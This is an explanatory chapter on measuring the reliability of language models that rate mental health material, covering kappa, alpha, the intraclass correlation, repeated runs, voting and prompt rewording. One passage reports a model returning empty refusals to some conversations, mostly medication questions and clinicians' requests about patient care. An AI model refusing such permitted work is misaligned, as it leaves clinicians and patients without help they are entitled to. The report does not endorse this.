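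The choice of weights can change kappa considerably even when the ratings stay the same. If two raters each sort 100 callers into four risk levels, with 25 callers in each level, they might match on 70 callers and be one level apart on the other 30. If those disagreements are spread evenly across the three boundaries between levels, kappa is 0.60 without weights, 0.76 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the weights.

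Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, such as three models that read the same notes. It also works when different people rate different cases, which is why *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* planned to use it for ratings of journal policies.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It takes any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and works with categories, ordered levels or numerical scores. Its formula compares disagreements instead of agreements:

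$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the ratings among the cases.

Missing ratings are common in model studies because models sometimes refuse to answer. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to 10 of 610 mental health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Alpha can be calculated without the missing answers, but if a model skips the most difficult patients, its alpha on the rest will probably be too high.

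### Why alpha can turn negative

Low values of alpha can mislead in a different way. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one per day, from an invented user who gradually develops psychotic ideas. Four psychology students rated how well each reply recognized the problem, from 1 (naive engagement) to 4 (a stable clinical view of it). Here humans rated chatbots, but alpha would be calculated the same way if models rated patients.

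Alpha was 0.76 across all the replies. For individual chatbots, it ranged from 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to below zero for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet the students agreed more about those four chatbots than about any others. They never went beyond naive engagement, so almost all their replies were rated 1.

For example, suppose two raters score 30 replies, and each gives one reply a 2 and the rest a 1. If they give the 2s to different replies, they agree on 28 of 30, or 93%. But randomly pairing the 60 scores would also produce about 7% disagreement, so alpha is −0.02. If both raters had given only 1s, alpha would be undefined, because the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance would both be zero.

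If a study tests a model only on healthy volunteers, or only on inpatients with severe depression, a low alpha may also reflect the lack of variety among the participants. The distribution of the ratings and the raw agreement show whether it does.

Overall alpha can also be fairly high when one rater differs from the rest. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, one student gave higher ratings than the others, and that student's quadratic-weighted kappas with them were about 0.7. The kappas among the other three were 0.91 to 0.95.

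### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, most researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance due to real differences between people. When every rater scores every patient, the variance has three parts: lasting differences between patients ($\sigma_p^2$), constant differences in severity between raters ($\sigma_r^2$), and everything else ($\sigma_e^2$). Generalizability theory extends this division to wording and other sources. The two main forms of the ICC are

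$$\text{absolute agreement} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

The consistency form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) excludes differences in raters' severity, while the absolute-agreement form includes them. Suppose model A gives five patients PHQ-8 totals of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, and model B scores each patient 4 points higher. The estimated variances are 40 for patients, 8 for raters and 0 for everything else, so the ICC is 40/40, or 1.0, for consistency and 40/48, or 0.83, for absolute agreement. With a cut-off of 10, model A flags three patients and model B flags four. Kappa for this screening decision is only 0.55, even though both ICCs are high.

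Like alpha, the ICC depends on how varied the patients are. If model A's totals were 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, absolute agreement would fall to 0.56, even though model B still scored everyone 4 points higher. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) recommends at least 30 varied subjects and three raters where possible.

Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC, which come from a few choices about the study:

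- **Who rates whom.** If each patient has a different set of raters, a one-way form is necessary, and it can't separate a strict rater from random noise. If the same raters score everyone, a two-way form can.
- **One rating or an average.** The average form divides the rater and error variances by the number of raters. For the four students in the study by Sterna and colleagues, the ICC was 0.82 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of all four. A clinic that will use a single rating needs the single-rater figure.
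- **Scores or ranks.** Absolute agreement is the right choice whenever someone compares the score with a fixed threshold, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, explain. Most clinical uses of a depression score involve such a threshold.
- **These raters or raters in general.** "Fixed" raters are the only ones of interest, while "random" raters stand for a larger group.

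Choosing whether to treat raters as fixed or random is awkward when the raters are language models. A clinic that has settled on one configuration is interested only in that one, but researchers who draw conclusions about language models in general treat the models they tested as a sample from a larger group. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters are seldom if ever fixed, because other raters could nearly always have taken their place. That applies to models too, although researchers hardly ever pick models at random, and four models from the same company would represent the rest poorly.

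For repeated runs of one configuration, the one-way form of the intraclass correlation seems more natural than the two-way form, as long as the model and software didn't change between rounds. This is because a model's first run on one patient has no special connection with its first run on another. Koo and Li recommend a two-way form when one rater scores the same people several times, which suits a clinician who might become stricter by the second round.

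A researcher could calculate several forms of the intraclass correlation and publish only the highest value. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating all three single-rating forms, and reporting both consistency and absolute agreement when there are systematic differences between raters. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, at least one rater is systematically stricter or more lenient than the others.

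### Good consistency with poor agreement

Consistency can be much higher than absolute agreement. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four models and three human experts rated replies to 1,000 requests for mental health support on scales from 1 to 5. For GPT-4o's empathy ratings, consistency with the experts was 0.84, but absolute agreement was only 0.29. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 4.78 and the experts' averaged 3.96. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's informativeness ratings, consistency and absolute agreement were both 0.92, and the average was only 0.10 below the experts'.

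Subtracting 0.82 from all of GPT-4o's empathy ratings would remove only about half of its mean squared error, which is less than the consistency figure suggests. The consistency figure looks better because Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's ratings over all the conversations before calculating the ICC. It therefore measures how well GPT-4o ranked nine sets of replies, which is much easier than rating a single reply. Averaging patients' scores by clinic before comparing raters would hide errors about individual patients in the same way.

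Rank correlations also miss differences in how severely judges score. The three model judges in the study by Flathers and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. This difference hardly matters for ranking chatbots, but a patient near a cut-off could get a different result depending on the judge.

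### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.89 for kappa at the mood clinic and −0.09 to 0.56 for kappa in the screening programme. Both studies included 100 people, but only two in the screening programme were positive on both ratings, too few to rule out chance agreement.

Since runs are cheap, a study can easily produce 1,000 ratings from 50 patients by running a model 20 times on each. It still has only 50 patients. If $m$ is the number of runs per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same patient, then for estimating an average, such as the model's mean error, $N$ ratings are worth about

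$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 1,000 ratings are worth about 55. More runs give a better estimate of how much the model varies between runs, but they provide no information about patients who weren't in the study.

Kowalska and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale, because the two eyes of one dog tend to be alike. Treating the eyes as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. When the researchers kept each dog's eyes together, the combined kappa was 0.6, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.79. Sterna and colleagues had ratings for 449 daily replies but treated the sample size as 15, the number of chatbots, because the replies within a conversation depend on one another.

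The cluster bootstrap is a common way to calculate such an interval. For a study of 50 patients, the software draws 50 patients at random, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs for each patient drawn, then calculates kappa or the ICC. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method also avoids impossible values, such as the upper limit of 1.17 that a standard formula gave for kappa on the dogs' right eyes.

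Resampling patients shows how much the result might change with different patients, but not with different models. To cover both, a study would also need to sample models, and three or four are too few for a trustworthy interval. Even nine can leave much uncertainty. When Badawi and colleagues resampled the nine chatbots being assessed, the interval for GPT-4o's consistency on safety ran from 0.12 to 0.86.

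### Verbal labels

Many papers turn these numbers into words. The most popular scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. Agreement on the 100 callers would be "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect" depending only on how kappa is weighted.

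For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest the labels "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above that, so a value of 0.45 is poor as an ICC but moderate as a kappa. They also say that no standard values exist for acceptable reliability, and that readers should apply the labels to the whole confidence interval. AC1 has no accepted scale. It is generally higher than kappa, so *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* advises caution in applying kappa's labels to it.

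Badawi and colleagues based their ratings of reliability on the width of the confidence interval rather than the level of agreement. They therefore labelled GPT-4o's scores for guidance "good reliability" even though absolute agreement was 0.48, which is poor by Koo and Li's thresholds.

The number of decisions that would change is more informative than a label such as "substantial". At the mood clinic, where kappa was 0.73, the clinician would reject 5 of the model's 25 diagnoses and add 5 that the model missed. That level of disagreement might be acceptable for deciding whom to phone first, but probably not for deciding who gets treatment.

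## Running the same assessment again

The simplest reliability test is to give a model the same transcript and instructions twice and compare the answers. The patient, the interview and the wording stay fixed, so any difference comes from the model or the computers that run it.

### Why identical input can give different answers

One cause is the random sampling described earlier. Fixing the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its draws, makes the draws repeat, and setting the temperature to 0 removes them. But neither guarantees identical answers, because the probabilities can change slightly from run to run.

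The results change because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does a vast number of additions for every token, and their order affects the last digits of the result.

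The order in which chips add numbers depends on how busy the service is. *LLM-42* (2026), a proposal for making model output repeatable, explains that providers process requests from different users together in batches, and that chips split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same transcript can therefore get slightly different probabilities at quiet and busy times. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Horace He's 2025 article, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes at length, argues that the calculations are usually repeatable for a given batch and that the variation comes mainly from the changing load on the server. Many engineers had instead blamed chips that finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order.

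These differences are tiny, so at temperature 0 they matter only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. If ratings of 1 and 2 are almost equally probable, repeated runs could give either one, while a clear 3 should stay a 3. Written reasoning is more likely to change between runs because it contains many more tokens.

Engineers can fix the batch problem with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that runs models has begun to include these routines. The same paper cites evidence that answers at temperature 0 can also change with the type and number of chips and the numerical precision. A clinic that runs its own model can control all of these factors, but one that uses a commercial service depends on the provider.

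A test can also make a model look more repeatable than it is. Zhicheng Lin warns that some research software stores a model's reply and returns that copy when the same request is sent again. Adding a unique identifier to each prompt prevents this.

### Results from mental health material

The most thorough test of temperature is the crisis-line study by Thomas and colleagues, which ran Mixtral-8x7B thirty times per caller under each of nine combinations of temperature and prompt. At temperature 0, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was at least 0.94 for every risk level and prompt. The table compares agreement between runs at temperature 1 with agreement among the study's four human experts.

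| Risk level | Plain questions | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Moderate | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| High | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Very high | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, its repeated ratings agreed with one another less than the ratings of four different people did, at every risk level. This is a poor result, because one rater's repeated ratings should agree more than those of different raters. Under two of the three prompts, the model's ratings were least consistent at the middle risk levels, probably because the rating for a caller at moderate risk can shift to the level above or below.

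The study also reports alphas for total scores, some as low as −0.36. With thirty complete runs per caller, alpha can't fall much below −0.03, so the negative values probably come from the calculation rather than the model.

Perron and colleagues tested far more records but ran the model only twice. About 15,000 child welfare records happened to appear in two batches of data, and gpt-oss:20b classified them both times at temperature 0.2. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.98 for whether a record described any substance problem, 0.97 for alcohol, and 0.90 for opioids. It was lowest for stimulants, at 0.83. When one run found stimulants in a record, the other run missed them about 13% of the time.

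Most of those 484 stimulant disagreements probably occurred because one run overlooked a drug that the record mentioned. A human reviewer checked 100 records in which the model had found stimulants and judged the finding correct in 99. If that rate holds for both runs, false alarms can explain only a small part of the disagreements. The reviewer's check couldn't reveal the omissions because the study didn't measure how often the model missed each substance.

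Judgements about how people think seem to be less repeatable. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label cognitive distortions in 2,530 messages from a public collection of questions to therapists. Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thought, such as concluding from one failed interview that no one will ever hire you. Each model labelled every message five times with each of two prompts. Average kappa for GPT-4 was 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and 0.71 to 0.73 at temperature 0.7. For GPT-4o, the newer model, it was 0.62 to 0.63 at temperature 0.5 and 0.52 to 0.54 at temperature 0.7.

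### Newer models on other tasks

Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models, though neither concerns diagnosis. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, four models each graded 122 summaries that medical students had written about simulated patients, repeating every grade five times at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4's grades were almost perfectly repeatable, with kappas of 0.99 to 1.00. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.59 with the simplest prompt and at least 0.92 with the others. Mistral 7B, a small model that a hospital could run itself, reached only 0.32 to 0.52.

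Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines, given only facts such as age, income and party. Over ten runs at temperature 0.2, alpha was at least 0.97 on both questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. So a recent model can still be unstable at a low temperature, and a clinic would have to test its own configuration.

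### Averaging several runs

If a single run is too noisy, the obvious remedy is to average several. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much this helps. If one run has reliability $r_1$, the average of $k$ runs has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}.$$

If a single run has a reliability of 0.60, the average of three runs has a reliability of $1.8/2.2 = 0.82$. Five runs give 0.88 and ten give 0.94, so each extra run adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and equally noisy, which is reasonable when each one starts in a fresh session.

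The formula can also be reversed to estimate the reliability of a single run when a paper reports only the reliability of an average. In the study of student summaries, Mistral 7B's lowest intraclass correlation was 0.88, which looks good beside a kappa of 0.32. But the 0.88 is for the average of five runs, and the formula gives about 0.59 for a single run. The researchers suggest that systematic bias explains the gap between the two statistics, but averaging explains it better, because a constant bias would affect all five runs equally and couldn't make them disagree.

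Averaging runs reduces only the variation between them. In the invented example from the first section, the variances due to person, occasion and run were 16, 6 and 1. Averaging three runs cuts the run variance to a third, which raises repeat-run agreement from 0.96 to 0.99. Test-retest reliability rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 0.73, which is less than a second interview would achieve.

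### Majority voting

Diagnoses and risk levels can't be averaged, so researchers usually take the most common answer across runs. Suppose each run has a 70% chance of correctly identifying a caller as being at high risk. A majority vote of five runs would identify this caller 84% of the time. If another caller is harder to assess and each run has only a 40% chance, the vote would succeed 32% of the time. Voting makes the answers more repeatable in both cases, but it reduces accuracy for people whom the model usually gets wrong.

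The crisis-line results fit this well. Thomas and colleagues measured the accuracy of a majority vote of thirty runs. Higher temperatures made single runs much less consistent but hardly affected the accuracy of the vote. Balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions of positive and negative cases that the model gets right, changed by at most 0.08 for any prompt and risk level. But even with voting, the model given the plain prompt identified only about 6% of the callers at very high risk, at all three temperatures. It also detected only 4% of suicide plans, which probably explains some of the missed callers, since the scale gives plans triple weight.

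On a questionnaire, voting and averaging can give different results. If three runs return totals of 8, 9 and 16 on the PHQ-8, two of the three are below the cut-off of 10, so the vote is negative. The average is 11, which is positive. With an odd number of runs, voting gives the same result as comparing the median with the cut-off, so one outlying total can't decide the result on its own. However, voting doesn't take into account how far each total is from the cut-off.

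Voting on individual items can also distort the total score, because it keeps only the most common answer to each item and discards the rest. In the earlier example of the eight questions with divided probabilities, voting over enough runs would give a total of 8, the same as at temperature 0, while averaging would give 10. Averaging therefore seems better for a severity score.

Sharma and colleagues used a stricter rule than a simple majority, keeping a label only if it appeared in at least four of five runs. A label that the model assigns half the time would pass a simple majority vote 50% of the time, but this rule only 19% of the time. They marked messages without a stable label as ambiguous and left them out of their later tests. This removed 6% of messages for GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 and 25% for GPT-4o at 0.7. A clinic couldn't leave patients out, but it could send those with ambiguous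 results to a clinician.

When a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, it may make sense to act if any run is positive. With five runs, this rule would identify the difficult caller above 92% of the time. But if each run wrongly flags a random 10% of low-risk callers, the five runs together would flag 41% of them.

Neither averaging nor voting removes an error that every run shares. For example, the model may apply a criterion too strictly, misunderstand a dialect or lack information that the interviewer never asked for. Huang and Lee checked this by comparing the most common answer over ten runs with single runs drawn at random. With either method, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions varied only about a quarter as much as people's real answers.

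### How many runs are enough

Published studies use anything from two runs to thirty, often without giving a reason. Zhicheng Lin suggests between 5 and 100, depending on how much the answers vary, or a rule that fixes the precision in advance. Under this rule, the researcher keeps running the model until the 95% confidence interval for the mean score is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $h$ is the desired half-width, the number of runs is roughly

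$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{h}\right)^2.$$

For a half-width of 0.2, the rule requires about 9 runs if the standard deviation is 0.3, 24 if it is 0.5 and 96 if it is 1. Lin proposed the rule for studies that give psychological tests to the models themselves, but the arithmetic is the same when a model rates a patient. The rule also needs a minimum number of runs, because three identical answers in a row would give an interval of zero width and stop the process too soon.

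A half-width of 0.2 on a five-point scale is 5% of the range, which on the PHQ-8 would be 1.2 points. With the probabilities in the example above, totals have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so about 13 runs would be needed to reach that precision. But that patient's average is 10, exactly at the cut-off, so no practical number of runs would settle whether she screens positive. For a patient whose average is 16, three runs would be enough. It would be more efficient to start every patient with a few runs and add more only for those near a cut-off, though some would remain undecided.

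More runs also can't make up for a poor choice of temperature. Thomas and colleagues suggest that even thirty runs may be too few for a stable vote at the higher temperatures.

### Whether a repeatable answer is more likely to be correct

*Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Hanss, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answer deserves more trust when the model repeats it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered 150 multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature 0.6. The questions came from a book for psychiatrists preparing for their board exam. On the first attempt, the models got 58%, 84% and 87% right, respectively.

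The more consistently a model answered a question, the more likely its first answer was to be correct. The correlation was 0.68 for GPT-4, 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for GPT-3.5 (the abstract gives 0.34). The published percentages imply that GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on about 119 questions, and that about 95% of those answers were right. On the other 31 questions, its first answer was right only about 42% of the time. Consistency was also a far better guide to correctness than the models' stated confidence. GPT-4o rated its confidence above 70 out of 100 on every question, including all those it got wrong.

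The runs weren't independent. From the second attempt on, the researchers listed the model's earlier answers in the prompt to bring out inconsistency. Seeing the list might have encouraged a model to try something new or to repeat itself, so the correlations could differ in ordinary use. The book was also available online before the models were trained, so they may have memorized answers, which would be both consistent and correct.

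Still, some link between consistency and accuracy is to be expected, because if two runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o did in all ten runs for about a quarter of the questions they got wrong. Sharma and colleagues give an example from the therapy messages, in which a mother writes that her five-year-old daughter hears voices. With one of the prompts at temperature 0.5, GPT-4 labelled the message as personalization, or taking too much responsibility for events, in all five runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in all five.

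In that study, three psychology experts reviewed 101 messages on which GPT-4's stable labels differed from the original human labels. Their judgments were evenly split between the two, and they agreed poorly with one another (kappa of 0.20).

Consistency is an even worse guide for choosing between models. In the study of student summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 with the simplest prompt had a kappa of 1.00 between runs but matched the experts' scores only 59% of the time. Mistral Large had a kappa of 0.66 with the same prompt and matched them 76% of the time. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.59 to 0.94, but it still matched the experts 58% of the time. In the survey simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly repeatable when it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% of them disagreed.

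Among Baihan Lin's 880 raters, repeat-run agreement was strongly linked to accuracy, but all the raters were small open models, and some were probably too weak to do the task. Among more capable models, differences in accuracy seem to come more from how each model interprets the scoring rules, and a model can repeat the same mistaken interpretation on every run.

The most defensible use of consistency is therefore to find, within one configuration, the patients whose ratings need a second look. This works only if the temperature is high enough for repeated runs to reflect the model's uncertainty. At temperature 0, Mixtral's runs with written reasoning agreed almost perfectly on which callers were at moderate risk (0.98), but its balanced accuracy for that group was 0.53, barely better than chance. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 0.27, so the crisis line would at least have had a reason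 not to rely on those ratings.

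## Rewording the instructions and changing irrelevant details

Repeat runs use identical wording, but in practice two clinics that adopt the same model will almost certainly write different instructions for it, and two patients with the same symptoms will describe them differently. A reliable rater should give about the same score for any equivalent wording. Researchers usually test this by paraphrasing part of the prompt, but some of the changes they call paraphrases alter the task.

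### What counts as a paraphrase

The table gives an example of each kind of change for the invented woman who can't face cooking.

| What changes | Original | New version | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | Complete the PHQ-8 on the patient's behalf | Fill in the PHQ-8 for this patient | Yes |
| Wording of the patient's account | Most evenings I can't face cooking | Most evenings I can't bring myself to cook | Yes |
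| Rating policy | Rate each symptom using the interview | Rate any symptom she didn't mention as absent | No |

Rewording the instructions or the account tests parallel-forms reliability, but changing the rating policy doesn't. For example, if the woman never mentioned her appetite, the original policy lets a model infer a rating from the missed dinners, while the new one requires a 0.

The two kinds of instruction can have different effects. In Baihan Lin's study, the experienced-psychiatrist instruction changed a median of 7% of screening decisions, and the instruction to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent changed 21%. Pooling these results as "prompt sensitivity" would make the models look less reliable than they were.

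### Building a set of equivalent wordings

Zhicheng Lin recommends varying a prompt's punctuation, the labels and order of its answers, and whether it is phrased as a question or a statement. A clinician or a model can draft the versions. Experts then check that each one keeps the original meaning, and a trial run shows whether the versions also produce similar results.

It seems sensible to have clinicians who didn't write the versions check them. They could be asked whether any patient should get a different rating under one prompt than under the other, which is more specific than asking whether the two prompts mean the same thing. For example, "How often has she felt down?" and "How badly has she felt down?" look similar, but a patient with mild low mood every day should score high on the first and low on the second.

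Models can agree with one another and still differ from clinicians, so it is risky to use them as the only checkers. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts and three models judged 330 invented cases. The models' median agreement with one another was above 0.93 in every condition. But agreement among all five raters on one item, about threat, was only 0.10 for cases that a model had written from the simplest prompt.

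Translations need similar checks. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, compared English and Chinese versions of the same material. They translated questionnaire items by hand, then translated them back to check whether the meaning had changed. For longer texts, they used translation software, had GPT-4.1 compare the two versions, and inspected a random sample themselves. This is practical for a large collection, but most of the translations were checked only by a model.

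Researchers should score the results by comparing the answers for each patient, since overall accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pathology slides, found that paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Accuracy did not detectably change, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

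Some of the disagreement between two wordings would also have occurred between two runs of the same wording. Suppose that wording A screens a patient positive in a share $p_A$ of runs, and wording B in a share $p_B$. One run of each will disagree with probability $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$. Two runs of the same wording disagree, averaged over A and B, with probability $p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

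$$(p_A - p_B)^2.$$

If wording A flags the woman in 70% of runs and wording B in 40%, a run of A and a run of B will disagree 54% of the time. But two runs of the same wording will disagree 45% of the time on average, so rewording adds only 9 percentage points. In a study that ran each wording once, all of the 54% would appear to come from the rewording.

For severity scores, the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation works well, with the wordings taking the place of raters.

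### Irrelevant details and hospitalization risk

A patient's record also contains facts that are irrelevant to the assessment and shouldn't affect the score. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) tested whether they do, using 50 synthetic patients. Each profile had 15 relevant features, such as current diagnosis, depression score, hours of sleep and employment. The researchers then added details they considered clinically insignificant, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate, five at a time up to a total of 50.

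Four models estimated each patient's risk of hospitalization under four framings of the task. The neutral framing asked only for a score. The logical one asked for explicit causes, the human-impact one stressed personal consequences and vulnerability, and the clinical-judgment one told the model to act as an expert. With 11 versions of each profile and five repetitions, this came to 44,000 runs.

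The measure of instability was the absolute change from the patient's original score,

$$\Delta = \left|\,\bar{r}_{\text{with added details}} - \bar{r}_{\text{original}}\,\right|,$$

where each $\bar{r}$ is the average of five runs with the same model and framing. The table shows the p-values for whether instability rose as the number of added details increased. A small p-value means that such a trend would be unlikely if the number of details made no difference.

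| Model | Neutral | Logical | Human impact | Clinical judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.673 | 0.005 | 0.954 |

Only 8 of the 16 results in Panda and colleagues' table meet the significance threshold of about 0.004 that they set to allow for the number of tests. Their abstract nevertheless describes a significant increase in instability for all models and prompts. GPT-4o mini became less stable under every framing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't clearly become less stable under any. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the logical framing, the one-sided p-value of 0.999 suggests that instability fell, if anything, as details accumulated.

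The measure is also biased upward, because it takes absolute values of differences that include random variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the added details have no effect, two averages of five runs will still differ by about $0.5s$ on average. This bias could partly explain why the largest jump came with the first five details. The original profile has an instability of zero by definition, so the first comparison is also the first to include random variation. A second set of runs on the original profile would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

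Instability was highest on average with the logical framing and lowest with clinical judgment. Panda and colleagues suggest that the logical prompt increased instability by requiring models to put a number on every feature. Some of those numbers were odd, such as the 0.5 added to one patient's risk for having a driver's licence, on the grounds that it was a "potential barrier to accessing care". But the framings also set different rules for calculating risk, so they aren't equivalent wordings. Since the measure compares each framing only with its own starting point, it can't show whether the same patient would get different risk scores under two framings.

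The experiment needed 11 versions of each patient, so it used synthetic profiles, which limit what it can show about practice. The profiles were tidy lists with nothing missing, whereas clinical notes are full of gaps, ambiguity and irrelevant remarks that come up for a reason. The patients had no real outcomes, so nobody can tell whether a changed score was worse than the original. The list of insignificant details is also debatable, since it includes exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast, all of which might reasonably matter to a psychiatrist assessing someone who may be depressed.

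### Changing the definition of suicide risk

In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) studied how the definition of risk affects ratings. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels: a passing mention of suicide, passive thoughts of death, active thoughts with signs such as researching a method, and an attempt or immediate danger. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts using the same written definitions, and their quadratic-weighted kappas with the first psychiatrist and each other ranged from 0.94 to 0.96.

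In one part of the study, Krishnan and colleagues varied only the prompt given to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a standard clinical prompt, a version that put more emphasis on urgency and protective factors, and a conservative version that told the model "when in doubt, classify higher". The model's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each of the four levels equal weight, was 0.508, 0.512 and 0.526 respectively. The researchers concluded that the framing was robust to paraphrase.

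That conclusion is too strong. The conservative prompt changes the rating policy, and the extra emphasis in the second version may do so as well. Individual posts can also change ratings while F1 scores stay similar. Accuracy was 53.1% with the conservative prompt and 51.4% with the standard one, so at least nine posts must have changed level, and the number could be far higher.

The study's main result is a much larger difference between two systems. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the clinical definitions in its prompt, reached a macro F1 of 0.562, while the best result from OpenAI's moderation system, which scores text for self-harm content without those definitions, was 0.395. The researchers credit "clinical framing" but acknowledge that the comparison changes the system as well as the definition. To separate the two effects, they would need to run the same model with a prompt that names the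 risk scale but doesn't define its levels. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the definitions and the prompt, which probably helped the models that received them.

Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short rationale before its rating lowered its accuracy on the Reddit posts from 59.1% to 45.0%, but raised it from 72.1% to 76.5% on 405 single sentences written by a clinician. Differently worded prompts that give matching results on short, clean statements therefore need to be tested again on long, rambling ones.

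### Reworded and translated cases

Fewer studies keep the task the same and reword the patient's account. Baihan Lin cites one, *Same patient, different words, different diagnosis?* (Alkaeed et al., 2026), as evidence that rewording clinical cases can change the diagnosis. The most detailed results for mental health come from translation.

Xu and Hu had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B rate the severity of depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Each model rated every post 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese at temperature 0, and Xu and Hu took the most common answer in each language as the model's rating. Accuracy was low and similar in both languages. GPT-4o's accuracy was 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 44.7% in English and 41.7% in Chinese.

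The errors were less balanced. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. If language had no systematic effect, the two numbers for each model should be about equal. The downward shift was largest for posts about moderate or severe depression, where an underestimate is most likely to keep someone from getting help.

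Xu and Hu translated both the instructions and the posts, so the shift could come from either. A version with English instructions and Chinese posts would help separate the two effects. Poor translation is a less likely explanation, because a second translation method gave errors in the same direction, although their size varied.

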